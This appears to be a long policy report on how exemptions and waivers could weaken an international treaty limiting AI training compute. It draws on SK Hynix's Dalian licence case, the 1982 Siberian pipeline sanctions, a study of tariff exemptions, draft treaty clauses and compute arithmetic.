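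The host government also has an interest in a plant that cannot move. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the Harvard economist Raymond Vernon described the "obsolescing bargain" between foreign companies and their hosts. Before a company invests, it can choose among countries, so governments compete for it with tax breaks and promises. Once it has built the mine or factory, it can no longer threaten to go elsewhere, and the host government can raise taxes or impose new conditions. Vernon was thinking mainly of mines and oil fields. The pattern tends to be weaker in manufacturing, where a host that demands too much may lose the new technology that keeps the factory competitive.

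A foreign-owned chip plant in China is vulnerable to two governments. China controls the land, the power supply and access to local customers, while the United States controls many of the tools and parts without which the plant would gradually stop running. SK Hynix has a lot to lose from action by either government. *SK Hynix scraps $45 billion New York chip plan* (Ma, 2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, cites TrendForce estimates that China accounted for 40 to 45% of the company's NAND output and 35 to 40% of its DRAM output in 2025. The NAND figure is about double an earlier press estimate for the Dalian plant.

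China wants the plant to grow, but the United States does not. A host government in China's position can press the owner to expand, which gives the owner a reason to ask Washington for permission. A limit on AI training could work the same way, with a host state that wanted a large training run pressing the data centre's foreign owner to seek an exemption.

### SK Hynix's request for Dalian

SK Hynix agreed in 2020 to buy Intel's NAND plant in Dalian for $9 billion. It took control of the plant shortly before the United States imposed its sweeping controls on chipmaking tools, according to a Reuters investigation carried in AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). The plant supplies Solidigm, SK Hynix's American subsidiary, which makes solid-state drives for data centres. No other factory makes the type of 192-layer memory that Solidigm uses, according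 to TechSpot's *SK hynix reportedly offers to build a NAND fab in the US* (2026).

SK Hynix finished a second building at Dalian, known as Mod B, in 2023. Memory prices were low, so it installed some tools and left much of the space empty. By the autumn of 2026 its subsidiary Solidigm was selling every drive it made. SK Hynix had already paid for the building and could raise output by buying only tools, so its investment gave it a reason to expand as well as to stay.

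The tools needed an American licence, and SK Hynix's licence for 2026 did not cover expansion. The company therefore offered a deal in which Solidigm would build two NAND plants at Marcy, in upstate New York, for about $45 billion, and might eventually invest $100 billion there. The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026), another Reuters report, reports that Solidigm made these plants conditional on approval for the tools. Extra sales from Dalian were to help pay for the American plants.

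The offer appealed to an administration that was pressing SK Hynix to manufacture in the United States. In late August Solidigm's co-chief executive, Richard Chin, met the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that the officials seemed excited about the investment and eager to work things out. Solidigm's executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times between then and early November, and wrote several versions of their licence applications with the department's help.

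The Treasury Department would also have had to waive its separate restrictions on American investment in Chinese technology before SK Hynix could buy tools for Dalian. Treasury officials told the company they would wait to see what the Commerce Department did. Leland Miller, a member of a congressional commission on US-China relations, thought nothing would move "without a green light from the White House".

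SK Hynix argued that filling Mod B would not add capacity, because it had built the cleanroom, the dust-free hall where chipmaking machines stand, in 2023. But Nam (2026), in *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*, reports that Washington appeared to regard the plan as an expansion or an upgrade.

Washington had the stronger argument. SK Hynix told Reuters in October that it was not pursuing an increase in capacity, but the New York offer depended on one, since sales from the existing tools were evidently not enough to fund the offer. If a company defines capacity by floor space, adding tools to an empty hall does not increase it. But tools matter more than floor space to a regulator who cares how many memory chips a plant in China can make.

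At a meeting in late October, Kessler held to his position that the United States did not want more American tools to go to China for upgrades or expansion. The department never formally refused the licence. On 3 December, New York officials learned that Solidigm was withdrawing, and Reuters reported the decision the next day. Solidigm ended its option to lease the land, according to TechSpot's *Solidigm has scrapped its $45 billion NAND plant in New York* (2026). A person familiar with the matter said the department had still not granted the licences. Solidigm said it was exploring sites around the world and had not made a decision.

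### The licence or the memory market

A spokesperson for New York's governor blamed the Trump administration for failing to "clear a path" for the investment. But one of Reuters' sources said a slowdown in the NAND market had also contributed, and there is good evidence for a slowdown. TrendForce found that NAND prices fell across all product lines in November, ending a rally that began in late 2025. It expected supply to exceed demand in 2027, after Chinese cloud companies cut their orders.

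Solidigm also had money problems. SK Hynix had considered listing Solidigm on an American stock exchange to raise funds, but dropped the idea on 23 October, citing market conditions. South Korean authorities had worried that a listing would harm SK Hynix's shareholders. A federal tax credit for new plants was also due to expire at the end of the year. Anthony Picente, the executive of the county where Solidigm would have built the plant, mentioned both the licences and the tax credit. He said the company could not get everything in place to commit to "this site, or to any site", according to China Money Network's *SK Hynix Drops $45 Billion New York Chip Factory Plans* (2026).

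The market might therefore have ended the New York plan even if SK Hynix had received its tools, but it does not explain why the company lacked them. Kessler restated his refusal in late October, and in early November an industry official quoted by Nam still spoke of a supply shortage. The department had been holding back for weeks while the New York plant was still on offer. The fall in prices probably helps explain why SK Hynix stopped waiting, since an exemption is worth less when the plant earns less.

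Vernon's bargain also suggests that neither side could safely have gone first, even in a strong market. SK Hynix had the most influence over Washington before it built anything in New York. Afterwards it would have had a second plant it could not move, and it would still have needed a new licence for Dalian every year. Washington, in turn, could not easily have recovered the tools if Solidigm had taken them and then postponed the American plants.

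A phased deal, with a batch of tools for each completed stage of building, might have helped. Tian Feng, a Chinese analyst whom Ma interviewed, expects South Korean chipmakers to favour phased investment. He also argued that long delays can derail a project without any formal refusal. Li Yong, a trade researcher quoted in the same article, said American restrictions undermine the businesses that would pay for American factories. *Global Times* has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the sequence of events at Dalian is consistent with it.

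The US government could also use tariffs to press companies to build factories in the United States, so it had less need to offer them exemptions in return for investment. On 4 December, the day Reuters reported the withdrawal, President Trump threatened tariffs of up to 300% on companies that do not set up production in the country.

Under the second premise, a firm in SK Hynix's position should get what it asks for. SK Hynix had a plant it could not move, an offer of $45 billion and access to a cabinet secretary, but after more than three months it had no licence. The department may still approve one. For now, the company has permission to keep its plant running but not to fill the empty half of a building, so the premise needs at least to distinguish permission to operate from permission to expand.

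### When governments back the firm: the Siberian pipeline

European companies had more success against American controls in 1982 because their governments took their side. The Soviet Union was building a pipeline of about 4,500 kilometres to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe, and in 1981 it had ordered turbines and compressors from European manufacturers. Many of these machines used American parts or designs. In December 1981, after Poland's communist government declared martial law, President Reagan stopped American firms from supplying oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union.

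On 18 June 1982 he extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American firms and to foreign companies that used American technology under licence, including for contracts they had already signed. John Brown in Scotland, AEG-Kanis in West Germany and Nuovo Pignone in Italy were building turbines around rotors from the American manufacturer General Electric. Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texan company, was making compressors. These firms would have to break either American law by delivering or their contracts by refusing.

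Their governments rejected the ban. Britain forbade four companies, including John Brown, to comply with it, using a 1980 law against foreign interference in British trade. On 23 August the French government ordered Dresser France to deliver its compressors, and a Soviet ship left with the first of them days later. In September a Dutch court ordered the subsidiary of another American firm to fulfil its Soviet contract. West Germany and Italy also backed delivery.

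The US Commerce Department responded by cutting Dresser France off from American goods and technology, then penalized the British, Italian and West German manufacturers. The dispute damaged relations within NATO more than it damaged the pipeline. European governments pointed out that Reagan wanted European manufacturers to give up trade with the Soviet Union while American farmers kept theirs. He had ended an embargo on American grain sales to the Soviet Union in 1981 and offered to extend the grain agreement during the dispute. Reagan lifted the pipeline sanctions on 13 November, less than five months after extending them. He attributed the decision to an agreement with the allies on trade with communist countries, but France said it was not party to any such agreement.

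None of the European firms won a waiver. Washington instead withdrew the whole rule, which helped every affected firm, including American suppliers that had lost business to foreign competitors. The episode is therefore better evidence of how governments can help firms than of what firms can achieve on their own.

It also mattered who already had the equipment. The European manufacturers had the factories, the workers and some of the American parts, so a French minister could order a delivery and have it carried out. SK Hynix lacked tools that belonged to American companies, and neither Seoul nor Beijing could order those companies to ship them. Without the tools, SK Hynix could only look for substitutes, and it has reportedly tested some Chinese ones.

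### Who won exemptions from American tariffs

Dalian and the pipeline were high-stakes cases involving famous firms. In *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger and more ordinary set of requests. From July 2018 the first Trump administration imposed tariffs on Chinese goods, eventually covering imports worth about $550 billion a year. Any importer could ask the US Trade Representative, the president's trade office, to exempt a product. An approval covered every firm that imported the same product, lasted a year and could be renewed. In this report's terms, it was a temporary carve-out.

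The office said it would favour a request if the tariff would seriously harm American interests, buyers could not find the product outside China, or the product was not strategically important to China. Fotak and colleagues examined whether political connections also mattered. They collected 52,747 applications and kept the 7,015 from publicly traded firms with complete data. The office approved 1,022 of these, or 14.6%.

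They then matched each firm to its lobbying expenses and the donations of its political action committee, a fund that collects money from employees and passes it to candidates. They used figures from the 2016 election cycle, two years before the tariffs, so that firms could not have donated to escape them. They divided these sums by the firm's assets and estimated a probit model, a type of regression for yes-or-no outcomes, controlling for the firm's size, profitability, industry and product.

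| Difference between applications | Change in the chance of approval |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation more in donations to Republicans | +3.94 percentage points |
| One standard deviation more in donations to Democrats | −3.40 percentage points |
| One standard deviation more in lobbying | +2.15 percentage points |
| Substitutes available outside China | −3.3 percentage points |
| Finished product, as opposed to a part | −1.71 percentage points |

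Republicans held the presidency at the time, so this pattern fits a system of rewards and punishments. If donations only let firms explain their problems to officials, giving to Democrats should not have hurt a firm's chances of an exemption. The result for donations held up in many checks, including one that removed the industries most generous to Republicans. The result for lobbying was weaker and lost statistical significance when the researchers allowed for differences between states.

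The donations cost firms little compared with the expected benefit. For a firm with $10 billion of assets, a one-standard-deviation increase in donations to Republicans is about $60,000. That increase went with a 3.94-percentage-point better chance of approval, which was worth about $2 million because an approval raised the median firm's market value by about $51 million. This comparison assumes that the donations caused the better odds, which a study of this kind can make plausible but cannot prove. Firms that could lose a plant would have far more at stake than these importers.

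Even so, most approvals did not depend on politics. Fotak and colleagues estimate that without donations and lobbying the office would have approved 928 applications instead of 1,022. They conclude that the most important factor was one of the stated criteria, strategic importance to China, which they measured by whether the product fell under the industrial plan "Made in China 2025". Falling under the plan lowered the chance of approval by an estimated 67.3 percentage points, because the office "virtually never" approved such products.

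That figure is hard to believe. The paper's summary table shows that 62% of approved applications were for products under the plan, compared with 35% of rejected ones. These shares imply that the office approved about 23% of applications for products under the plan and 9% of the others. A regression can reverse a raw difference by comparing similar products, but products that made up most of the approvals cannot have had almost no chance of approval. The other estimates may still be sound. They suggest that political donations mattered about as much as whether a substitute existed.

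The researchers repeated the analysis on a second programme, which exempted firms from tariffs on steel and aluminium. Its stated test was stricter. According to *Who obtains political exemptions?* (Born, Brown and Hasija, 2024), a firm could get an exemption for steel if no American producer could supply the amount and type it needed. The Commerce Department ran the process with other agencies, published each request for comment and was overseen by an inspector general. It approved almost 89% of 14,671 requests from publicly traded firms, and neither donations nor lobbying had any measurable effect on approval.

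Fotak and colleagues attribute the lack of favouritism to closer oversight. The high approval rate is another possible explanation, because an office that approves nearly every request has little room to favour particular firms. The comparison shows that a well-supervised process can be free of favouritism and still exempt almost every applicant. Supervision addresses who gets an exemption, but a limit on AI training would also have to control how many are granted.

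The researchers, writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, caution that their findings come from a single administration. The study also leaves out private companies and has little data on sunk investment. Its closest measure is a firm's capital spending in the previous year relative to its assets, and firms that spent more were less likely to win exemptions. This measure covers only one year and combines spending at home and abroad, so it is a poor guide to what a firm has sunk in a foreign plant and only weak evidence against the second premise.

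### Conditions for success

Firms have done best when they asked to continue existing operations. Samsung and SK Hynix got relief within days of the October 2022 rule and an annual licence when their open-ended status ended, and phone companies kept getting support for their Huawei networks for fifteen months. These requests are easier to grant because refusing them causes immediate and visible damage, while a firm that is refused permission to expand can keep operating as before. Firms can sometimes get more, as SK Hynix did in 2023 when its status also covered newly controlled tools, but the South Korean government was then asking for it and Washington wanted South Korea's help with supply chains.

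A firm's chance of getting an exemption also depends on who can object. Before 2018, American importers usually sought tariff relief from Congress, which bundled hundreds of requests into bills that could pass only if no member objected. Ludema, Mayda and Mishra (2013), in *Protection for Free?*, studied these bills from 1999 to 2006. According to Fotak and colleagues' summary of that research, requests were less likely to succeed when other firms spoke against them, and lobbying money had little or no effect. A competitor with a formal opportunity to object may be a better defence against exemptions than an impartial official. Under an agreement on AI training, the competitor would be a rival government, which might stop objecting once it wanted an exemption of its own.

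The pipeline dispute also raises the question of what the firm still needs from the side that wants to restrict it. A chip plant needs a constant supply of foreign parts, so the governments that control those parts can make its owner comply with a licence, as Washington has done at Dalian. A data centre, by contrast, already has its chips, which can run for years. If its host government ordered it to continue, as France ordered Dresser, other governments could cut off future chips but could not stop those already installed.

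This makes the second premise more plausible for data centres than the Dalian case suggests, and it makes a modest exemption matter more. Permission to keep operating existing equipment is a small concession when the equipment makes storage chips, but it would let a data centre with 10,000 H100s complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations every three to five weeks. This assumes the chips average between a third and a half of their top speed, as they typically do in real runs.

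## Exemption clauses in draft AI agreements and how much computing they could release

A data centre that already has its chips can start a large training run on the day its owner gets permission. The fourth premise, that exemptions would release enough compute to defeat a limit, therefore depends on what the exemption clauses permit and how fast the exempt chips could work. Scher and colleagues wrote a full treaty text, so their draft is the best place to look for such clauses.

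### The ways out of the draft treaty

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and puts runs above 10²² under supervision. An Executive Council, at first made up of the United States and China, would set policy and appoint a Director-General to a four-year term. The Director-General would lead the Coalition Technical Body, which would do the daily work.

Every run between the two thresholds needs a licence. The operator must show the technical body its training code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. The code may use only methods on the technical body's whitelist. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents reaches 10²² operations in 17 minutes, so nearly all commercial training there would need both approvals.

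The draft agreement bans runs above 10²⁴, but Article IV(4) lets the technical body authorise exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and any other activity the Director-General deems safe. An exemption can permit runs above the ban under the technical body's oversight, or give runs between the thresholds a presumption of approval. The article sets no maximum size for an exempt run, no limit on the number of exemptions and no end date.

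Either council member can veto the technical body's decisions, which makes a carve-out hard to obtain but also hard to withdraw. If the body later decided to end a carve-out, the government whose firms used it could veto that decision. The other government might still be able to block carved-out runs through its inspectors, whose approval is required for each run above 10²², but the draft does not specify whether they keep that power over these runs or whether the technical body's oversight replaces it.

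Two less obvious clauses could also serve as exemptions. A government that discovers a run above the thresholds must report and halt it, but the run may resume if the technical body approves, which amounts to a waiver after the fact. The Director-General may also change the thresholds immediately for thirty days when inaction would pose a security risk. Scher and colleagues probably had tighter limits in mind, but the clause does not rule out looser ones. If no council member vetoed a looser limit, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could perform 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in those thirty days.

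The draft grandfathers AI models that predate it but, to prevent large improvements to them, forbids anyone to train them further in a run of more than 10²³ operations. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations. The definitions do not say whether successive runs on the same model count together. If they do not, ten runs just under the cap would add almost 10²⁴ operations to an old model, though the inspectors could refuse any of these runs. Grandfathering also gives a developer that expects a treaty a reason to finish its largest run before the treaty takes effect.

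Member states may transfer chips to one another with a presumption of approval, but transfers of chipmaking tools need the council's unanimous consent. Scher and colleagues reason that chips last only a few years, whereas a plant can make new ones for many, and that a country might join, build up its production and then withdraw. The council may also cap chip production at a level that allows for replacing old chips and "modest expansion for approved applications". The US government and the owners of memory plants in China already disagree about what counts as maintenance rather than expansion, and the council would face the same dispute under this clause.

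Another clause lets the technical body adapt its inspection methods to a site's sensitivity, relying more on automated checks and giving foreign inspectors less physical access. Scher and colleagues included it partly because militaries and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring, and they concede that unequal treatment could look unfair. The clause makes forbidden training harder to detect, although it does not permit any.

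### Why two vetoes can block exemptions or multiply them

A government with a veto has a reason to refuse its rival an exemption. But it also has a reason to want one for its own firms, which the rival can veto. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each government values its own exemption at 5 and counts the other's as a loss of 3. Each then gains 2 if both exemptions are approved. Both governments would gain under any numbers in which each values its own exemption more than it minds the other's.

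| | China approves the American request | China vetoes the American request |
|---|---|---|
| **The US approves the Chinese request** | Each gains 2 | The US loses 3, China gains 5 |
| **The US vetoes the Chinese request** | The US gains 5, China loses 3 | Nobody gains or loses |

If the two governments decide separately and only once, each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, so both requests fail. If they can combine the requests into one package, each prefers the package to nothing, so both requests pass. Repeated dealings can have the same effect, because a government that refuses today can expect its own request to be refused next month. The draft does not prevent the council from bundling requests.

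Vetoes therefore protect best when governments fear each other's exemptions. If each government counted the other's exemption as a loss of 6, the package would leave both worse off and neither would sign it. Governments might also fear their own exemptions, since Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence would threaten everyone, whoever built it. Leaders who believed this would have little use for an exemption above the ban threshold. They would need to believe it to sign the treaty, but the belief could fade after some quiet years, while an exemption would keep its commercial value.

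The table also leaves out the other member states, which have no veto. The council's two members can amend the treaty text by agreement. COCOM also required the consent of all its members, but there every government affected by an exception had a vote.

An even trade would be difficult because the United States has far more compute than China. Epoch AI estimates in *AI chips* that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If each government exempted 1% of the chips on its territory, American firms would get about seven times as much exempt compute as Chinese ones. China might ask for equal amounts instead, or for something other than training. The same council decides on transfers of chipmaking tools, so Beijing could consent to an American exemption in exchange for access to tools. The two governments made a similar trade across issues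 in 2025, when Washington paused its affiliates rule and Beijing paused its controls on rare earths.

### Higher thresholds and joint projects

Other proposals set the threshold for a ban much higher. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the figures in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, all from 2025. The last two also forbid computing above a set speed, regardless of the total amount of computing used.

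| Proposal | Ban on runs above | Supervision or licence above | Ban on speeds above | Time to reach the ban at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 10²² | No fixed figure | – |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | No figure | No figure | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁹ operations a second, or about 10,000 H100s | 3.2 years |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s | 116 days |

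A speed limit can delay the benefit of an exemption. A firm with a waiver from the ceiling of 10²⁷ operations but not from the speed limit would gain nothing until it reached that ceiling. This would take more than three years under Miotti and colleagues' figures and four months under Aguirre's.

A ban with a higher threshold should also attract fewer requests for exemptions. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A firm could do a training run fifty times as large without exceeding 10²⁷, whereas the ban in the draft by Scher and colleagues would have stopped GPT-4's training after a twentieth of the work. But a high threshold reduces the demand for exemptions by allowing every firm to do the larger training runs that exemptions would have allowed for only a few. Scher and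 colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous.

Finke also prefers relief for everyone, through gradual increases in the limit. Raising it from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ operations would let any site with 1,000 H100-equivalents complete a run of the new maximum size in under four months. This would release far more compute than a waiver for one data centre, but it would at least treat rivals alike. Finke warns that if the agreement had a fixed expiry date, firms could concentrate their lobbying on the decision to renew it.

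Some proposals reserve the largest training runs for one project. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in 2023 that a multinational consortium be the only institution permitted to develop advanced AI. Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies that would carry out frontier training runs in highly secure facilities, absorb the remaining projects in stages and negotiate with adversaries last. Under this plan, states without a certified system of AI regulation could not import advanced chips.

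A joint project is in effect one large exemption with a single holder. Firms would have no reason to ask for separate waivers if nobody could get one, and inspectors could concentrate on a few sites. Lobbying would shift to who belongs to the project, who supplies its chips and whose data centres it uses. A country outside the project would lack a permanent exemption that its rivals held, which makes Belfield's version hard to combine with a treaty that China must also sign.

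### How many operations an exempt site could perform

In their time estimates, Scher and colleagues assume that chips train in 8-bit arithmetic at half their top speed. An H100 then performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a run's length in seconds is its number of operations divided by 10¹⁵ and by the number of chips. The draft treaty counts 8-bit operations at full value, so a firm could not double its allowance by using less precise arithmetic.

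| Exempt H100-equivalents | 10²³ (cap on further training of old models) | 10²⁴ (ban in Scher and colleagues) | 10²⁵ (ban in Al Ramiah and colleagues) | 10²⁷ (ban in Miotti and colleagues and in Aguirre) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 17 minutes | 3 hours | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 202,000 | 8 minutes | 83 minutes | 14 hours | 58 days |

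The last row is 1% of the world's AI chips, based on an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. They call the units chips, but the count is almost certainly in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives roughly 20 million H100-equivalents as the total that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. The two units can differ a good deal. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the AI chips it makes for Google, equal to 2 million H100-equivalents. The calculation needs H100-equivalents, so the result of about two months for 10²⁷ operations is still correct.

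Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines an H100-equivalent by a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which matches the draft treaty's assumption. Chips run below their specified speed in practice, and a firm that trained in 16-bit arithmetic would need twice as long. Buyers also take months to install the chips they receive, so Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025. One per cent of these would need ten to fourteen weeks to perform 10²⁷ operations.

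Epoch AI found that the world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025, which implies sales of about 13 million H100-equivalents that year. It also found that quarterly sales have been growing about 2.5 times a year. At that pace the stock would reach around 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and 1% of it would perform 10²⁷ operations in a little over three weeks. An exemption that covered a fixed percentage of the world's chips would therefore release more compute every year, and better algorithms would make each operation more useful.

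Nobody can predict what share of chips governments would exempt, and 1% is only an illustration. That 1% could all be at one site rather than spread across many small exemptions. Epoch AI lists a data centre with 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, and the capacity of the largest data centre has doubled about every seven months since August 2024.

These figures support the quantitative part of the fourth premise. One exempt site of moderate size could exceed a ban threshold of 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ in days. To exceed a threshold of 10²⁷, the site would have to be among the largest in the world or run for years.

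### Harm that adds up and harm that arrives at a threshold

An exemption of 1% would hardly matter under many treaties. Ozone-depleting chemicals, for example, do harm roughly in proportion to the amount that reaches the atmosphere, so exempting 1% of emissions keeps about 99% of the benefit. Scher and colleagues fear that an AI model will escape human control. A single model capable of escaping could do all of that harm even if every other developer in the world had complied, while weaker models would do none of it.

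Suppose that AI training becomes catastrophic at some unknown scale, which is equally likely to fall in each of the four tenfold ranges between 10²⁴ and 10²⁸ operations. Suppose also that all developers use the same methods.

| Exempt training | Total operations | Harm if it adds up | Chance of catastrophe if it begins at an unknown scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run of 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 1 unit | 25% |
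| Ten runs of 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10 units | 25% |
| One run of 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10 units | 50% |

If harm grows with the total computing that exemptions release, it makes no difference how officials divide that computing among firms. But if harm begins only when a run passes a certain size, the largest run matters and the number of runs does not. Ten small waivers would then do less damage than one large waiver, so counting exemptions would be misleading. Governments tend to both renew and widen exemptions, and in this case widening them is more dangerous.

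Developers learn from each training run, so ten runs of 10²⁵ operations would probably improve the methods used in the eleventh. Several exempt sites might also combine their chips in one run. The draft treaty tries to prevent both by restricting research on better training algorithms and on methods of distributing a run outside monitored facilities. Small exemptions would begin to add up if those restrictions failed.

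The legal threshold also includes a safety margin. Scher and colleagues set it at 10²⁴ operations because they expect models of that scale to be safe with current algorithms, and because it leaves room for algorithms to improve. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that predates any agreement, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. A waiver for a run of that size, using methods no better than those of existing models, would use up some of the margin without defeating the treaty's purpose. A waiver for 10²⁷ operations would allow a thousand times the limit, which is more than the margin could plausibly cover.

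### Whether monitoring makes an exempt site harmless

Supporters of exemptions can reply that these numbers all measure what the chips could do, and that a fully monitored exempt site releases no forbidden computing. The owner has declared the site, and inspectors can check the code before a run, examine the model during training and order a pause if they see worrying abilities. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a system to prevent violations at the sites it covers, because someone can cut the power to the whole building as a last resort.

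The reply is persuasive for owners who only want to keep running existing models, which the draft treaty already allows. With current methods, training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running one, so inspectors can require slow network cables that leave the chips able to serve customers but poorly suited to large training runs.

The case for a carve-out is weaker above the ban's threshold. The draft limits operations because a model's abilities are hard to predict, yet Article IV(4) asks the Director-General to deem some activities safe in advance. Safety is easier to judge in advance for a system that steers a car than for a general-purpose model, and a firm with money at stake will describe its project as specialised. Inspecting the code and data would often reveal a false description, but a specialised model that learns from a wide range of text or video may fall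 between the two categories.

A site with permission to train must keep its fast network, which removes the physical barrier to forbidden work and leaves inspection as the only safeguard. The draft gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain its conduct. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could pass 10²⁴ operations before the acknowledgement was due and reach 4 × 10²⁴ by the time of the explanation. Inspectors at the site would probably report a violation sooner, but they could not stop a run that the host government wanted to finish unless they controlled the power or could disable the chips remotely. The draft permits remote shutdown but does not require it.

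Inspection would be weakest at sensitive sites, where foreign inspectors might have less access. The council would have to agree unanimously to a challenge inspection of a suspected undeclared site, so the United States or China could veto one on its own territory. Each would still have its intelligence services, and the draft allows countries to use force as a last resort.

Koopmanschap and Barten are confident in monitored sites, but they set aside the commercial, legal and sovereignty frictions that give rise to exemptions. They also leave out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement and what would happen after someone detected a violation. A power switch is reliable only if officials are allowed to use it, and a government that has just exempted a site for the sake of its investors has reasons to hesitate. Koopmanschap and Barten's survey supports the claim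 that monitoring is technically possible, but it leaves open whether exemptions would weaken an agreement before hidden data centres did.

### Who would ask to be let off

Labs with long computing contracts would be among the first to ask for exemptions. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, Epoch AI found, and rent most of it from cloud companies. OpenAI alone had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a power capacity of 1.9 gigawatts. In April 2026 Anthropic signed contracts with Amazon and Google for multi-gigawatt expansions that will take several years to complete, according to Epoch AI. It has also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2.

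A commitment of this kind is a sunk investment to the extent that the lab must pay even if it is not allowed to train new models. The lab could still use the chips to serve existing models, so its loss would depend on how long customers kept paying for models that no longer improved. Besides a waiver for new runs, it would probably want a cap higher than 10²³ operations on further training of its existing models, so that it could keep them up to date.

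The cloud companies that own the data centres would support these requests, since a lab that cannot train needs to rent less. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. In mid-2025 Meta devoted roughly half of its AI chips to the systems that choose posts and advertisements, which are large models similar in type to chatbots. If training one of them took more than 10²⁴ operations, Meta would need its own exemption, and it could reasonably argue that a better advertising system does not threaten human survival.

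Owners of data centres abroad would need help from both their own government and the host state. If 72% of AI compute is in the United States and 10% in China, about 18% is in the rest of the world, or some 3.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The host states have jobs, tax revenue and electricity contracts at stake, but the draft treaty gives them no seat on the council. They can recommend amendments, which the council may ignore, or join its discussions by invitation. A state that withdraws must give up its large clusters or disable them during a year's notice, so leaving would not save its data centres. A host state would therefore have the most influence before it signed, when it could make an exemption a condition of signing.

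Chipmakers would ask for permission to continue their research as well as to keep their plants open. The draft limits production and also restricts research on better AI chips and better ways to make them, which would threaten companies such as Nvidia and TSMC that depend on selling a new generation every year or two. Unlike data centre owners, chipmakers have a formal way to apply. The division of the technical body that defines forbidden research may change the definition at the request of researchers, organisations or governments.

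Militaries would ask for exemption from inspection more than from the computing limit. Their requests would be the hardest to judge, because officials could not explain in detail what a secret data centre was for without revealing secrets. A rival would have good reason to refuse. But both council members have armed forces and intelligence agencies that do not want foreign inspectors, so each could offer the other the same exemption.

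## The case that no agreement is possible without exemptions

Defenders of exemptions think Washington and Beijing would need to trade them to reach any limit on AI training, whereas critics think the chance of such trades shows how a limit would fail. Defenders argue that a government signing a treaty cannot know which industries will be in trouble in five years, or how hard they will press for help. If the treaty allows no exemptions, a cautious government will stay out or insist on terms too weak to constrain it, and a bolder one will sign and then break the treaty when the pressure comes. Defenders therefore think a treaty with exemptions should be compared with having no treaty, which is the realistic alternative, rather than with a perfect treaty.

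Finke applies a similar argument to AI. Governments will probably revise their views of AI's risks and benefits faster than their views on other subjects, so they will prefer an agreement that leaves them a plausible way out. If the agreement takes away too much of their freedom to decide, they become more likely to violate it.

### The price of stepping out

Political scientists developed the general argument in research on trade agreements. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) claim that governments facing uncertainty want escape clauses, that these clauses make agreements easier to reach, and that they work only if using them carries some penalty.

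The model has two countries and two stages. The countries first bargain over the penalty for using the clause, then each sets its trade barriers in a series of periods. Both do well if both keep barriers low, but each does better in any single period by raising its own. Governments care about consumers and firms' profits, and the weight they give to profits changes unpredictably as lobbying grows or fades.

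In each period, a government compares what it would gain by raising barriers with the penalty for using the clause. It keeps its promise unless the gain is larger, in which case it accepts the penalty, raises its barriers for that period and then returns to the agreement. The other government tolerates this because it may want to do the same later. The agreement breaks down only if the penalty is above the level at which using the clause and returning is worth as much as leaving for good. In that case, a government leaves at the first severe shock.

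A hypothetical example shows why the price of an exemption matters. Two identical states are considering a limit. Each gains 10 in any year when the other complies. Complying costs a state 4 in an ordinary year and 50 in a crisis, and one year in five is a crisis. Breaking or leaving the agreement would cost more than 50, so a member never does either. A state that uses an exemption avoids that year's cost of complying but pays the price, which nobody receives. If either state refuses to sign, both get zero.

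| Price of the exit | What each member does | Average result per year | Do they sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exit | Complies every year | −3.2 | No |
| 30 | Complies in ordinary years, pays in crises | −1.2 | No |
| 20 | Complies in ordinary years, pays in crises | +0.8 | Yes |
| 2 | Pays every year | −2.0 | No |

If an exemption costs 20, the other state complies in four years out of five, which is worth an average of 8 a year. Subtracting the average yearly costs of 3.2 for complying in ordinary years and 4 for exemptions in crises leaves a net gain of 0.8. Both states would join at any price between 4 and 24. They would do best with a price just above 4, the lowest that neither would pay in an ordinary year.

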